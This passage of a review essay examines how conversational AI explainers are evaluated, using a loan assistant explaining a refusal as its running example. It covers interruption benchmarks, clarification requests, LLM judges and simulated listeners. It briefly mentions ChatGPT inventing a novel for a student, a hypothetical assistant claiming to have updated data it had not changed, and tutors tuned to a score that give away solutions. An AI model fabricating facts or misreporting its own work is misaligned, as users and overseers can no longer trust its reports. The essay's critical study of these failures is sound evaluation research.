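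Of the four checks, IHBench doesn't test whether a system knows what it has delivered, because the model is told exactly where the user cut in. It does test whether the reply deals with the interruption, but it tests resuming less consistently. In one conversation, an assistant calls a disaster victim about a home inspection, and she interrupts to ask why she has to verify her case again. The assistant had been about to offer to continue in Spanish. The criteria require it to explain the verification, ask for her details, start a new sentence and avoid being dismissive, so a reply could meet all of them without making the offer. Similarly, an assistant could pass after Dana's "Just tell me what to do" even if it left out the second reason. That may be what she wants, but she would know less about the decision.

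### Stopping, resuming and acting on a correction

Suppose Dana had instead cut in with "But I paid off my store card last month." The assistant stops at once, thanks her and goes on to the second reason without repeating itself. It has handled the interruption smoothly, but the rest of its explanation may now be wrong. If the lender's data are out of date, she may be using 70% of her credit, not 90%, and the model might approve her. To act on the correction, the assistant would have to check the payment, update the figure, run the model again and explain the new result.

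In *Voice Agents*, a review of systems that converse by speech, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat recovering the dialogue, stopping the speech and cancelling an action as separate outcomes. They conclude that current benchmarks give clearer evidence about stopping and resuming than about whether the system correctly revised what it was doing. In one set of tests they cite, a model had already committed to the speaker's first request before the speaker corrected it. *EchoChain* (2026) makes the related criticism that several earlier benchmarks measure when a system yields and resumes but not the reasoning in its next reply.

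IHBench goes further than those benchmarks because its criteria for a correction include using the new information. But it assesses only the wording of the reply. An assistant that told Dana "Thanks, I've updated that" would sound as if it had made the change even if it hadn't. For a correction, the evaluator should also record whether the data changed, whether the system ran the model again, and whether the rest of the explanation fits the new result.

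### When the explainer misses part of the question

When two people talk at once, either may miss a word. If the assistant's own voice had drowned out Dana's "store card", the assistant would have heard only "does the 90% include my" and should have asked her to repeat the rest.

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a recording is missing information they need to answer a question. The researchers took 1,000 recordings from each of two sets of spoken questions and answers and covered the words containing the answer with noise. In one recording, a speaker says "I like steak the most", and the model has to name this person's favourite food. With "steak" covered, the recording no longer contains the answer. A reply gets 1 point for identifying what is missing and asking for it, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for a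 guess.

The average of these points, *R*, is combined with the model's accuracy on recordings that still contain the answer, *C*:

score = 2 × *C* × *R* / (*C* + *R*)

This formula gives a high score only if both parts are high. On the more conversational set, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of the answerable questions correctly but had an *R* of 1.0 out of 100, so it scored 2.0. A simple average would have given it 39. Gemini 2.5 scored highest on that set with 77.2 (*C* = 99.5, *R* = 63.0), but its *R* was 11.2 on the other set, which has longer recordings. Most of the seven models did better when the noise covered a longer stretch, which suggests that much of the difficulty is noticing a small gap.

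These results are weaker evidence about asking than the paper's title suggests, because *R* also gives credit for refusing to answer. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have an *R* of 50, higher than any of the seven models on the set with longer recordings and higher than all but Gemini on the other. An *R* of 25 could mean that a model asked for the missing word a quarter of the time, or that it never asked and refused half the time. In the paper's example of good behaviour, four models reply that they can't tell what the favourite food is, and none asks. The models also had little reason to ask, because they were answering questions about a recording of someone who wasn't talking to them, whereas Dana is on the line and can repeat herself.

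### No test of the listener

Neither IHBench nor "Pardon?" tests whether a listener understood anything after an interruption. IHBench uses simulated users and stops scoring after the assistant's next reply. In "Pardon?", the model itself is the listener. An assistant could do well on both and still leave Dana thinking her store card was the reason for the refusal.

The lender could test this with real callers. Whenever someone interrupted, the software would randomly either resume carefully, like the first reply in the table above, or answer the question without resuming, like the third. Afterwards, each caller would answer one question about what they had heard before the interruption, one about what they had asked, and one about the part they had not yet heard. The lender would have to give everyone the full explanation after the test.

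### Why people ask again

A listener may also let the explainer finish and then ask for the explanation again. In *Learning to Live with AI*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates. Their coding scheme separates two kinds of request that a simple count would combine. In the first, the student asks ChatGPT to simplify, expand or rephrase its answer, as in "write that in simpler words". In the second, the student corrects ChatGPT's misreading of the request, as in "no i mean without using boolean".

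The remedy depends on who misunderstood whom. Simpler words may help if Dana couldn't follow the answer, but they won't if the assistant answered the wrong question.

Phrase counts give a rough idea of how openly students signalled trouble. "Wrong" appears 80 times in the messages, "doesn't work" 34 times and "I don't get" only 3 times. The counts can't be used as frequencies for the two kinds of request, because a request like "write that in simpler words" contains none of these phrases. The categories can also be hard to tell apart. The message "explain points 2, 3 and 4. i dont get how to do that" serves as an example of both a student expressing confusion and a student requesting material to use. Ammari and colleagues report good agreement between automatic and human labels (κ = 0.83) for the broad category that contains both simplification requests and corrections of a misread prompt,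 but that figure doesn't measure how reliably anyone can separate the two.

People also ask again when nothing has gone wrong. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three purposes of a follow-up. If Dana had received a chart of the features that lowered her score, she might want to complement it with a description in words, replace it with a different kind of explanation (such as a comparison with similar applicants), or validate it by checking whether another method gives the same reasons. A request to validate an explanation may be a good sign, because she has to understand it to some extent before she can sensibly doubt it.

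### What a count of requests can mean

In a study of 54 people, Wijekoon and colleagues compared a loan chatbot that offered follow-ups with one that didn't. Ten of the 29 people with follow-ups explored only two of the three available topics, compared with 2 of the 25 without. The researchers took this to mean that the follow-ups had met people's needs. That is possible, and the free-text comments were favourable. But people with follow-ups also spent longer on the task, 18 minutes on average against less than 13, so some may have stopped because they were tired of it. The study measured satisfaction but didn't test understanding, so its results can't show which interpretation is right.

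A user who stops asking may also have given up. One student in the ChatGPT logs was looking for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT invented a novel, with a synopsis and publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but the log would look the same if the student had believed the answer and gone to look for the book, which may be what happened.

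A low count can therefore make the worse assistant look better. In this invented example, 100 people use each of two assistants and then take a short test:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 40 | 20 |
| Asked again and passed the test | 30 | 12 |
| Did not ask again | 60 | 80 |
| Did not ask again but passed the test | 45 | 44 |
| Passed in total | 75 | 56 |

B's listeners asked again half as often as A's, but this doesn't show that B's explanation was clearer, because 36 of B's listeners had not understood and said nothing, compared with 15 of A's.

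The count becomes more useful if the evaluator records a few other things with each request:

| What to record | Points to failure | Points to curiosity | Points to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the listener asks about | The same point again | A related matter | A narrower point that builds on the last answer |
| The answer just before | Missed the question or used an unfamiliar term | Answered the question | Answered the question |
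| A test question on what the explainer has covered | Wrong | Right | Right, or closer than before |

Kimi, the student with the algebra problem, gets the same worked answer three times and keeps making the same mistake. Dana might also ask three questions, but hers progress from why the lender refused her, to why card balances matter if she always pays on time, to whether paying off one card would be enough.

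None of these records is conclusive alone. A listener may repeat a question because she was distracted, and one who asks a narrower question may have misread the last answer. The listener's answer to the test question is the strongest evidence, but asking that question every time would change the conversation, so the evaluator could ask it after a random sample of requests.

People who stop asking leave no request to label, but the lender could test a random sample of them and record what they do next. Someone who phones a human adviser with the same question an hour later had probably given up on the assistant.

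In *FD-Bench*, Peng, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source voice systems with 1,200 interruptions in simulated conversations. Citing this work, Xu and colleagues report that systems often recognize a repeated request as a sign of trouble but don't consistently repair the problem. *EchoChain* points out that the simulated user's lines are fixed beforehand. The user therefore repeats a scripted request even after a perfect answer, so *FD-Bench* can test how a system handles repeated requests but not how often its explanations cause them.

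### Coming back days later

Three weeks after the call, Dana might ring again and ask, "What was it you told me about my cards?" The four checks still apply, but the standard for repetition changes. She may have forgotten the first reason the assistant gave, so repeating it could be right. But if her balances have changed, an accurate repetition of the old explanation would mislead her.

The assistant therefore has to keep track of what it told Dana and which parts are out of date. Xu and colleagues suggest evaluating the whole life of a stored memory, including how a system retrieves, updates, corrects and deletes it. They cite LongMemEval, a text-based benchmark that tests whether systems can combine information from several sessions, handle changed facts and decline to answer when they lack the information. Such tests could show whether the assistant still says 90% after Dana has paid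 off a card, but not what Dana remembers or understands.

The student logs cover more than a year and average 45 sessions per student, so researchers could search them for questions that a student repeated in a later session. Ammari and colleagues examined continued use, and expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a student would use ChatGPT less. But a student can keep using ChatGPT without returning to an earlier explanation, and one who does return may have forgotten it, never understood it, or now need it for a harder problem. To tell which, the evaluator needs to test the student at the end of the first conversation and at the start of the second, before the assistant explains anything. Dana had probably forgotten the explanation if she passed the first test and failed the second, but if she failed both, it had probably never worked.

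## Scoring the explainer's turns with experts, language models and simulated listeners

The lender will probably rewrite its assistant's instructions many times, and it can't run a new experiment with hundreds of applicants after each change. Developers therefore want a score they can compute from the transcripts. People, a trained program or a language model can score the assistant's turns, or another language model can play the listener and take the test. The score is useful only if real listeners also understand the higher-scoring version better.

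Researchers seldom check whether scores for an explainer's turns reflect what the listener understands, so anyone who relies on such a score is usually assuming that it does. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Of these, 76 provided evidence about the quality of the teaching or something stronger, but only 10 measured what people learned, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues point out that these are not failure rates, because some of the studies never set out to measure learning.

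### Checking turns for truth and consistency

Truth is the easiest property to check automatically, because the evaluator can consult the model being explained. The first step is to split a turn into separate claims, and the second is to find the output that would confirm or refute each one. For Dana's assistant, the checks might look like this:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| "You're using 90% of your available credit" | Look up the figure in Dana's data |
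| "That lowered your score more than anything else" | See whether this feature has the largest negative importance value |
| "The amount was fine" | Run the model again with smaller loans and see whether it still refuses her |
| "Plenty of people who always pay on time get this result" | Count the refusals among applicants with perfect payment records |
| "Paying down your cards would help soonest" | Run the model with lower balances and with other changes, then ask how quickly she could make each one |

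The third check tests the model directly, but the second only shows that the turn matches a feature importance method, which may describe the model badly. The last claim depends partly on Dana's circumstances, so the model's output isn't enough to verify it. A true turn can still mislead, as turn 2 did.

Checking turns one at a time also misses contradictions between them. Suppose the assistant tells Dana early on, "Your long credit history counted in your favour," and later says, "With a history as long as yours, the model saw more risk." Each sentence sounds sensible, but they can't both be true of the same decision. Ten turns make 45 pairs, so it helps to list the claims in each turn by feature and compare only those about the same feature. The list also needs dates, because "90%" and "70%" don't conflict if Dana paid off a card in between.

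Small error rates add up over a conversation. If each turn is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, the share of ten-turn dialogues with no false turn is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of listeners hear at least one false statement. For 95% of dialogues to be free of error, each turn would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time. Errors may not be independent, though. If half the turns were false in one dialogue out of ten and every other dialogue were perfect, the rate per turn would still be 95%, but 90% of dialogues would be clean. An evaluator should therefore report both the share of correct turns and the share of dialogues without a false one.

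### When people rate the answers

A developer could ask people to judge correctness instead. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 snippets from recorded chats about credit and diabetes predictions. In each, the system had answered a user's question from a template. The researchers gave an OpenAI model the same question, the earlier turns and the underlying explanation, and had it write an alternative answer. Nine experts in AI and 11 laypeople then rated both answers from 1 to 5:

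| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Every difference between the template and the language model is statistically significant except in laypeople's ratings of correctness (p = 0.42). The data therefore don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that laypeople found the language model more accurate. Experts rated it less accurate than the template, while laypeople did not.

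The gap was largest for feature importance, where experts rated the templates 4.55 for correctness and the language model 2.35. The chart used for these answers had a reversed axis, so that bars pointing towards a good result were positive. The prompt included an explanation of this, but the language model sometimes read the axis the usual way and so could tell someone that a fact had counted against them when it had helped. Laypeople still preferred the language model's answers about feature importance.

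Neither the experts nor the laypeople provide a reliable standard of truth. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with the same scale as kappa, was 0.02 for the experts' correctness ratings and 0.04 for the laypeople's. Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three people in each group who agreed best, so agreement across each full group was probably no better. A program that compared the sign of each claim with the sign of the importance value would have caught the reversed bars every time. People's ratings are better suited to coherence and usefulness, on which alpha was between 0.42 and 0.56. But the usefulness raters were not in the conversation and only judged whether an answer would help, and nobody tested whether it did.

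### Predicting quality from labelled turns

*Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* was an early attempt to automate the rating, using the turn labels described earlier. Alshomary and colleagues had three annotators label the Reddit dialogues, which averaged 8.7 turns, and score each one from 1 (no sign that the listener understood) to 5 (clear signs of understanding). The annotators agreed fairly well on the scores (α = 0.61). About a quarter of the dialogues received a 1 and another quarter a 5.

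The researchers then trained two language models to predict the score, using dialogues on 154 questions, and tested them on dialogues about 50 other questions. Some versions received only the text, while others also received a label before each turn. Always guessing the average score would have given an average error of 1.42 points. The better-performing setup had an average error of 1.17 points with text alone and 1.05 with labels, even when another program had predicted the labels. The labels therefore help, but an average error of about one point on a five-point scale is too large for judging a single conversation.

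A developer who tried to raise this score could also make the assistant worse. Explainers tested the listener's understanding in only 17 turns of the corpus, and 9 of these were in dialogues that scored 1. Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may have checked only after an explanation had failed. A program that learned to associate checks with low scores would still mark an assistant down for checking, even though Dana needed a check after turn 3.

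The target is also only a guess, because the annotators inferred understanding from what the listener wrote. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reflect what the listener understood. Dana's turn 3 shows how easily such a guess can be wrong.

### Similarity to a reference answer

Another way to score a turn is to compare it with a human expert's reply to the same question. BLEU and ROUGE, two measures developed for translation and summaries, count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to evaluate EMCEE, a system that answers typed questions about explanations of image classifiers. The reference answers came from the earlier experiment in which hidden experts replied to people looking at heatmaps.

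EMCEE started as LLaVa-1.5, an open model from 2023 that handles text and images. In each of several rounds, the system generated 2,000 practice conversations, a separate detector removed turns it classified as false, and the researchers trained the system on the rest. EMCEE's BLEU score was 81.6% higher than the original LLaVa-1.5's. That figure works out to the average of four improvements, from 41% for single words to 112% for four-word sequences.

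Shared words are poor evidence of shared meaning. Suppose the expert's answer to Dana is "The amount did not lower your score, but your card balances did." Here are two candidate replies:

- "The amount did lower your score, but your card balances did not." This uses exactly the same 12 words and is false.
- "It wasn't the loan; you've nearly maxed out your cards." This shares only "the" and "your" with the reference, but it is true and easier to follow.

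Measures that compare longer word sequences would lower the first reply's score slightly because of its word order, but it would still score far higher than the second. Scoring against a single reference also assumes that there is one best answer, while in a conversation the best answer depends on what the particular listener has misunderstood.

Because overlap doesn't guarantee understanding, Zhang and colleagues also gave 60 people the earlier experiment's task of choosing the most accurate classifier. Averaged over four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% after a conversation with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% after one with LLaVa-1.5, and from 45% to 47% after reading without a conversation. The gains differed significantly between groups (p = 0.007), although only five people in each group saw each method.

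The two systems rank in the same order by word overlap as by human learning. This is weak support for word overlap, since a random ranking of two systems would agree with human learning half the time.

The study also shows that listeners can learn from an explainer that is often wrong. Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and rated between 80% and 87% of them correct, depending on the type of question. The average, weighted by how often people asked each type, is about 84%. Conversations averaged about 11 answers, so if errors were independent, only about 15% of conversations would have had no incorrect answers.

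The detector could not have fixed this alone. It classified 79.5% of sentences correctly in a test set where half were false. Suppose it were equally accurate on true and false answers, and checked 100 answers of which 84 were true. It would flag about 13 of the 16 false ones, but also about 17 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. It was also trained on general statements about machine learning and explanation methods, so it might flag "there are no limitations to the method", but it could not determine whether a particular classifier had relied on the cat's head.

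*KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested more directly whether automatic scores track learning from science writing. People answered the same comprehension questions before and after reading generated news articles. The study compared each article's normalised gain with its word overlap, its similarity in meaning to the source, and a language model's ratings of its accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. None of these measures had a rank correlation above 0.30 with the gain, and several correlations were close to zero. The individual correlations are imprecise because the articles covered only 20 topics, but the results give developers little reason to expect that choosing articles by any of these scores would leave readers better informed.

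### Language models as judges of whole dialogues

A language model can score an entire conversation against written criteria, without a reference answer. Several recent projects have compared such judges with people, in maths tutoring (*MisconceptDialogue*, 2026), lessons in spotting bad arguments (*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, 2026) and question-based tutoring across subjects (*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction*, 2025). *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) scores individual responses, not dialogues, but separates the criteria in a useful way.

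| Study | Criteria | Human raters | Judge's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MisconceptDialogue* | Correct understanding, reasoning quality, whether the tutor reveals the answer, naturalness | Three, on 200 dialogues | κ = 0.74 to 0.91 with the majority |
| *Tackling the Root of Misinformation* | Pass or fail on recurring faults of tutors | Three, who resolved their disagreements | At least 80% accuracy on each criterion |
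| *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* | Fit to the persona, consistency, learning dynamics | Five, on 40 dialogues | r = 0.88, κ = 0.75 |
| *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts* | Usefulness, caring, sounding human | Eight experienced maths tutors | r = 0.62, 0.87 and 0.60 |

These figures are higher than the kappa of about 0.4 for IHBench's judge, partly because of the standard of comparison. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the judges agreed closely with the majority vote of three human annotators, while pairs of annotators agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.51 and 0.55 on the two sets of dialogues). A majority vote cancels some individual errors, so it is easier to match than any one person. Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. If only 10% of tutors committed a certain fault, a judge that passed every tutor would be 90% accurate without ever detecting the fault.

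The judge matched the maths tutors' ratings much better on how caring a response was than on how useful it was. A lender that relied on such a judge might end up with an assistant that reassures Dana very well but is no better at explaining why she was refused.

*SIT-Eval* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges also favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. It first tests its own judge on dialogues whose outcome the researchers already know. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found that language models rated highly detailed and symbol-heavy feedback more favourably than learners did. A judge could therefore give a high score to a thorough reply full of credit terms that Dana couldn't follow.

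A judge that agrees closely with experts may still not predict listeners' understanding. If its scores correlate at 0.8 with the experts' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.4 with listeners' test results, the judge's correlation with the test results could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87. It would be 0.32 if the part of the judge's scores that the experts' ratings don't explain were uncorrelated with the test results, which can't be checked without testing listeners.

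*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) compared the tutor's behaviour with students' scores on later exams taken without a language model. It counted how often each student received a full solution and how often they received only light help. Adding either count to the other predictors explained at most 0.7% more of the variation in exam scores, and none of the additions was significant. A plausible score of good tutoring can therefore fail to predict who learns. The type of help may still matter, because students weren't assigned to receive one type or the other, and those who were struggling may have received more solutions.

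Adak and colleagues report similar warnings from two benchmarks. On MathTutorBench, greater ability to solve problems did not come with greater ability to teach. In the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition in automatically assessing AI tutors' replies, the assessments were still imperfect.

### Simulated listeners

A judge reads a conversation from outside. A simulated listener takes part in it and then takes a test, which comes closer to measuring whether the explanation works. For the loan assistant, the procedure would be:

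1. Write a profile of a listener, including what she knows and what she gets wrong. For instance, she doesn't know the term "revolving credit" and assumes that lenders mainly care about the size of the loan.
2. Instruct a language model to play her, and give it the test.
3. Let it question the assistant for a limited number of turns.
4. Remove the transcript, or let the model keep only a short summary of what she would remember.
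5. Give it a second test and calculate the gain.
6. Repeat this with many profiles and with each version of the assistant, and compare the average gains.

Existing systems do parts of this. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025), simulated users with different personas question an explainer over several rounds, and a language model then judges the result. *ConSim* (2025) has a language model read a fixed explanation and then do the simulation task. The paper presents this as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worth running, not as a replacement for one.

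#### The simulator already knows the answer

The term "revolving credit" appears often in the training data of the language model playing Dana. The model is unlikely to misread "90% of your available credit", so turn 2 will look clear. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation's validity depends on specifying exactly what the learner knows and how that changes. However, a written profile alone often fails. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) explains that developers train language models to be correct and helpful, so a model fills the gaps in a student's knowledge with its own. Both *HACHIMI-II* and *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) call this competence leakage. Even a factually correct reply is a failure if the learner in the profile could not have given it.

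In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated students match real ones, using online chats between maths tutors and middle-school students. At each point in a chat, a language model wrote the student's next turn, and the researchers compared it with the real one. When the real student had made an error, models prompted to act like a student made the same error only 1% to 3% of the time. Models trained on other students' turns did so 5% to 8% of the time. This is a strict test, since a real student might make a different mistake on another day. But if a simulated listener almost never has the misunderstandings that real listeners have, it can hardly test how well an assistant repairs them.

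Simulators can often predict a model's answers without using the explanation, even when the test covers the model's odd behaviour. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulators that saw no explanation and no examples scored above 70%, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations usually raised the scores only slightly.

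In one comparison, an explanation linked "dentist" with dentistry and teeth, while another showed terms such as "Professor" and "Faculty". The two methods had the same average score (0.712), although a person would surely have found the first explanation more helpful.

Hiding the names of the professions behind labels such as "Class_1" blocks this shortcut but creates another. The simulator must now work out which profession each label stands for, so an explanation can score highly by revealing this. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only named the hidden profession, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend always including such an empty explanation in the comparison, using several simulators, and testing mostly on cases where the explained model is wrong. For the lender, the equivalent would be an assistant that tells listeners the answers to the test.

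#### Better simulators

As one remedy, *HACHIMI-II* asks the language model to predict what a particular student will do next, rather than pretend to be the student. The model can then use its knowledge of the right answer to work out where this student will go wrong. In tests on exam questions, the spread of simulated students' scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than with the strongest alternative. The approach could also help predict how Dana will react to an explanation, though that is harder than predicting exam answers.

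Soós and colleagues also published the closest comparison of simulated and human learning gains, though it used articles rather than conversations. They had 30 students answer questions before and after reading about 30 research topics, then adjusted a simulated reader to match. A language model that just answered the questions was far too accurate and never answered "I do not know". Giving it a persona changed little. The match improved when the simulator had to answer from a short written memory of the article, could answer "I do not know", and gave a probability for each possible answer, which the researchers used to draw one at random. The correlation between simulated and human gains rose from −0.06 to 0.26, which is still low.

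They used this simulator to select training articles for a news generator, then tested the generator on people. Readers' normalised gain was 0.78 with its articles and 0.72 with those of a competing generator (p = 0.048). The simulator ranked the two generators in the same order but gave much lower gains, 0.38 and 0.33, and it could not reliably predict on which topics people would learn more. The success is also modest because the generators did not differ significantly in raw gain (the score after reading minus the score before), and they differed in more than how their training articles were selected.

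#### Ranking explanations instead of predicting scores

A developer who only wants to choose the better of two versions needs the right order, not the right scores. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, state when a biased simulator will get the order right. Write *e* for the amount by which the simulator overestimates people's average score with a given explanation. The order is safe if

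|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |human score₁ − human score₂|

so a bias does no harm if it is about equal for both explanations. In the lender's invented trial, the assistant beat the letter by 74 to 55. If the simulator overestimated both by 15 points, the assistant would still win. But a simulator that already knows the jargon benefits the unclear letter most. It might score 95 with the letter and 93 with the assistant, overestimates of 40 and 19 points, and the lender would choose the worse explanation.

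Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models stand in for the participants of five published human studies. The average rank correlation with the human results ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 depending on the study. In the study that came closest to measuring understanding, people had learned to predict blood alcohol levels with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or none. The models learned an invented task with unnamed variables instead, so they could not rely on already knowing the formula. Eight of the 14 models produced the same ranking of the three conditions as the people did, when about two would be expected to by chance.

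This is encouraging for ranking very different kinds of fixed explanation, but it is weaker evidence about conversations, where the simulated listener also has to notice its confusion and ask about it. *StudentSim* (2026) cites teachers who found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. A listener like that reads every turn carefully and never gives up, so it wouldn't reveal when an assistant bores or overwhelms people. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, experts picked the simulated student's replies as real about as often as the real student's (41.7% and 42.1%), but believable replies don't show that the simulator learns from an explanation as a person would.

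### Testing the score itself

The lender can check any of these scores by applying it to transcripts from its own trials and seeing whether it predicts how well the listeners did on the test afterwards. It should mainly compare versions of the assistant to which it assigned people at random, because within one version, a judge may give high scores to conversations with quick listeners, who would have done well anyway.

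The number of versions matters more here than the number of transcripts. An uninformative score has a 1-in-2 chance of ranking two versions correctly, but only a 1-in-120 chance of ranking five correctly.

The score can also stop being a reliable check once developers tune an assistant to raise it, because they may find ways of raising it that don't help anyone. Adak and colleagues cite work in which training a tutor to increase simulated students' immediate success also made it give away more solutions. If a language model plays the listener and a similar one judges the conversation, they may both miss the same problems. The lender could use the score to discard weak versions cheaply, but it would need to test the finalists on new people, including some who, like Dana, start with the wrong idea.
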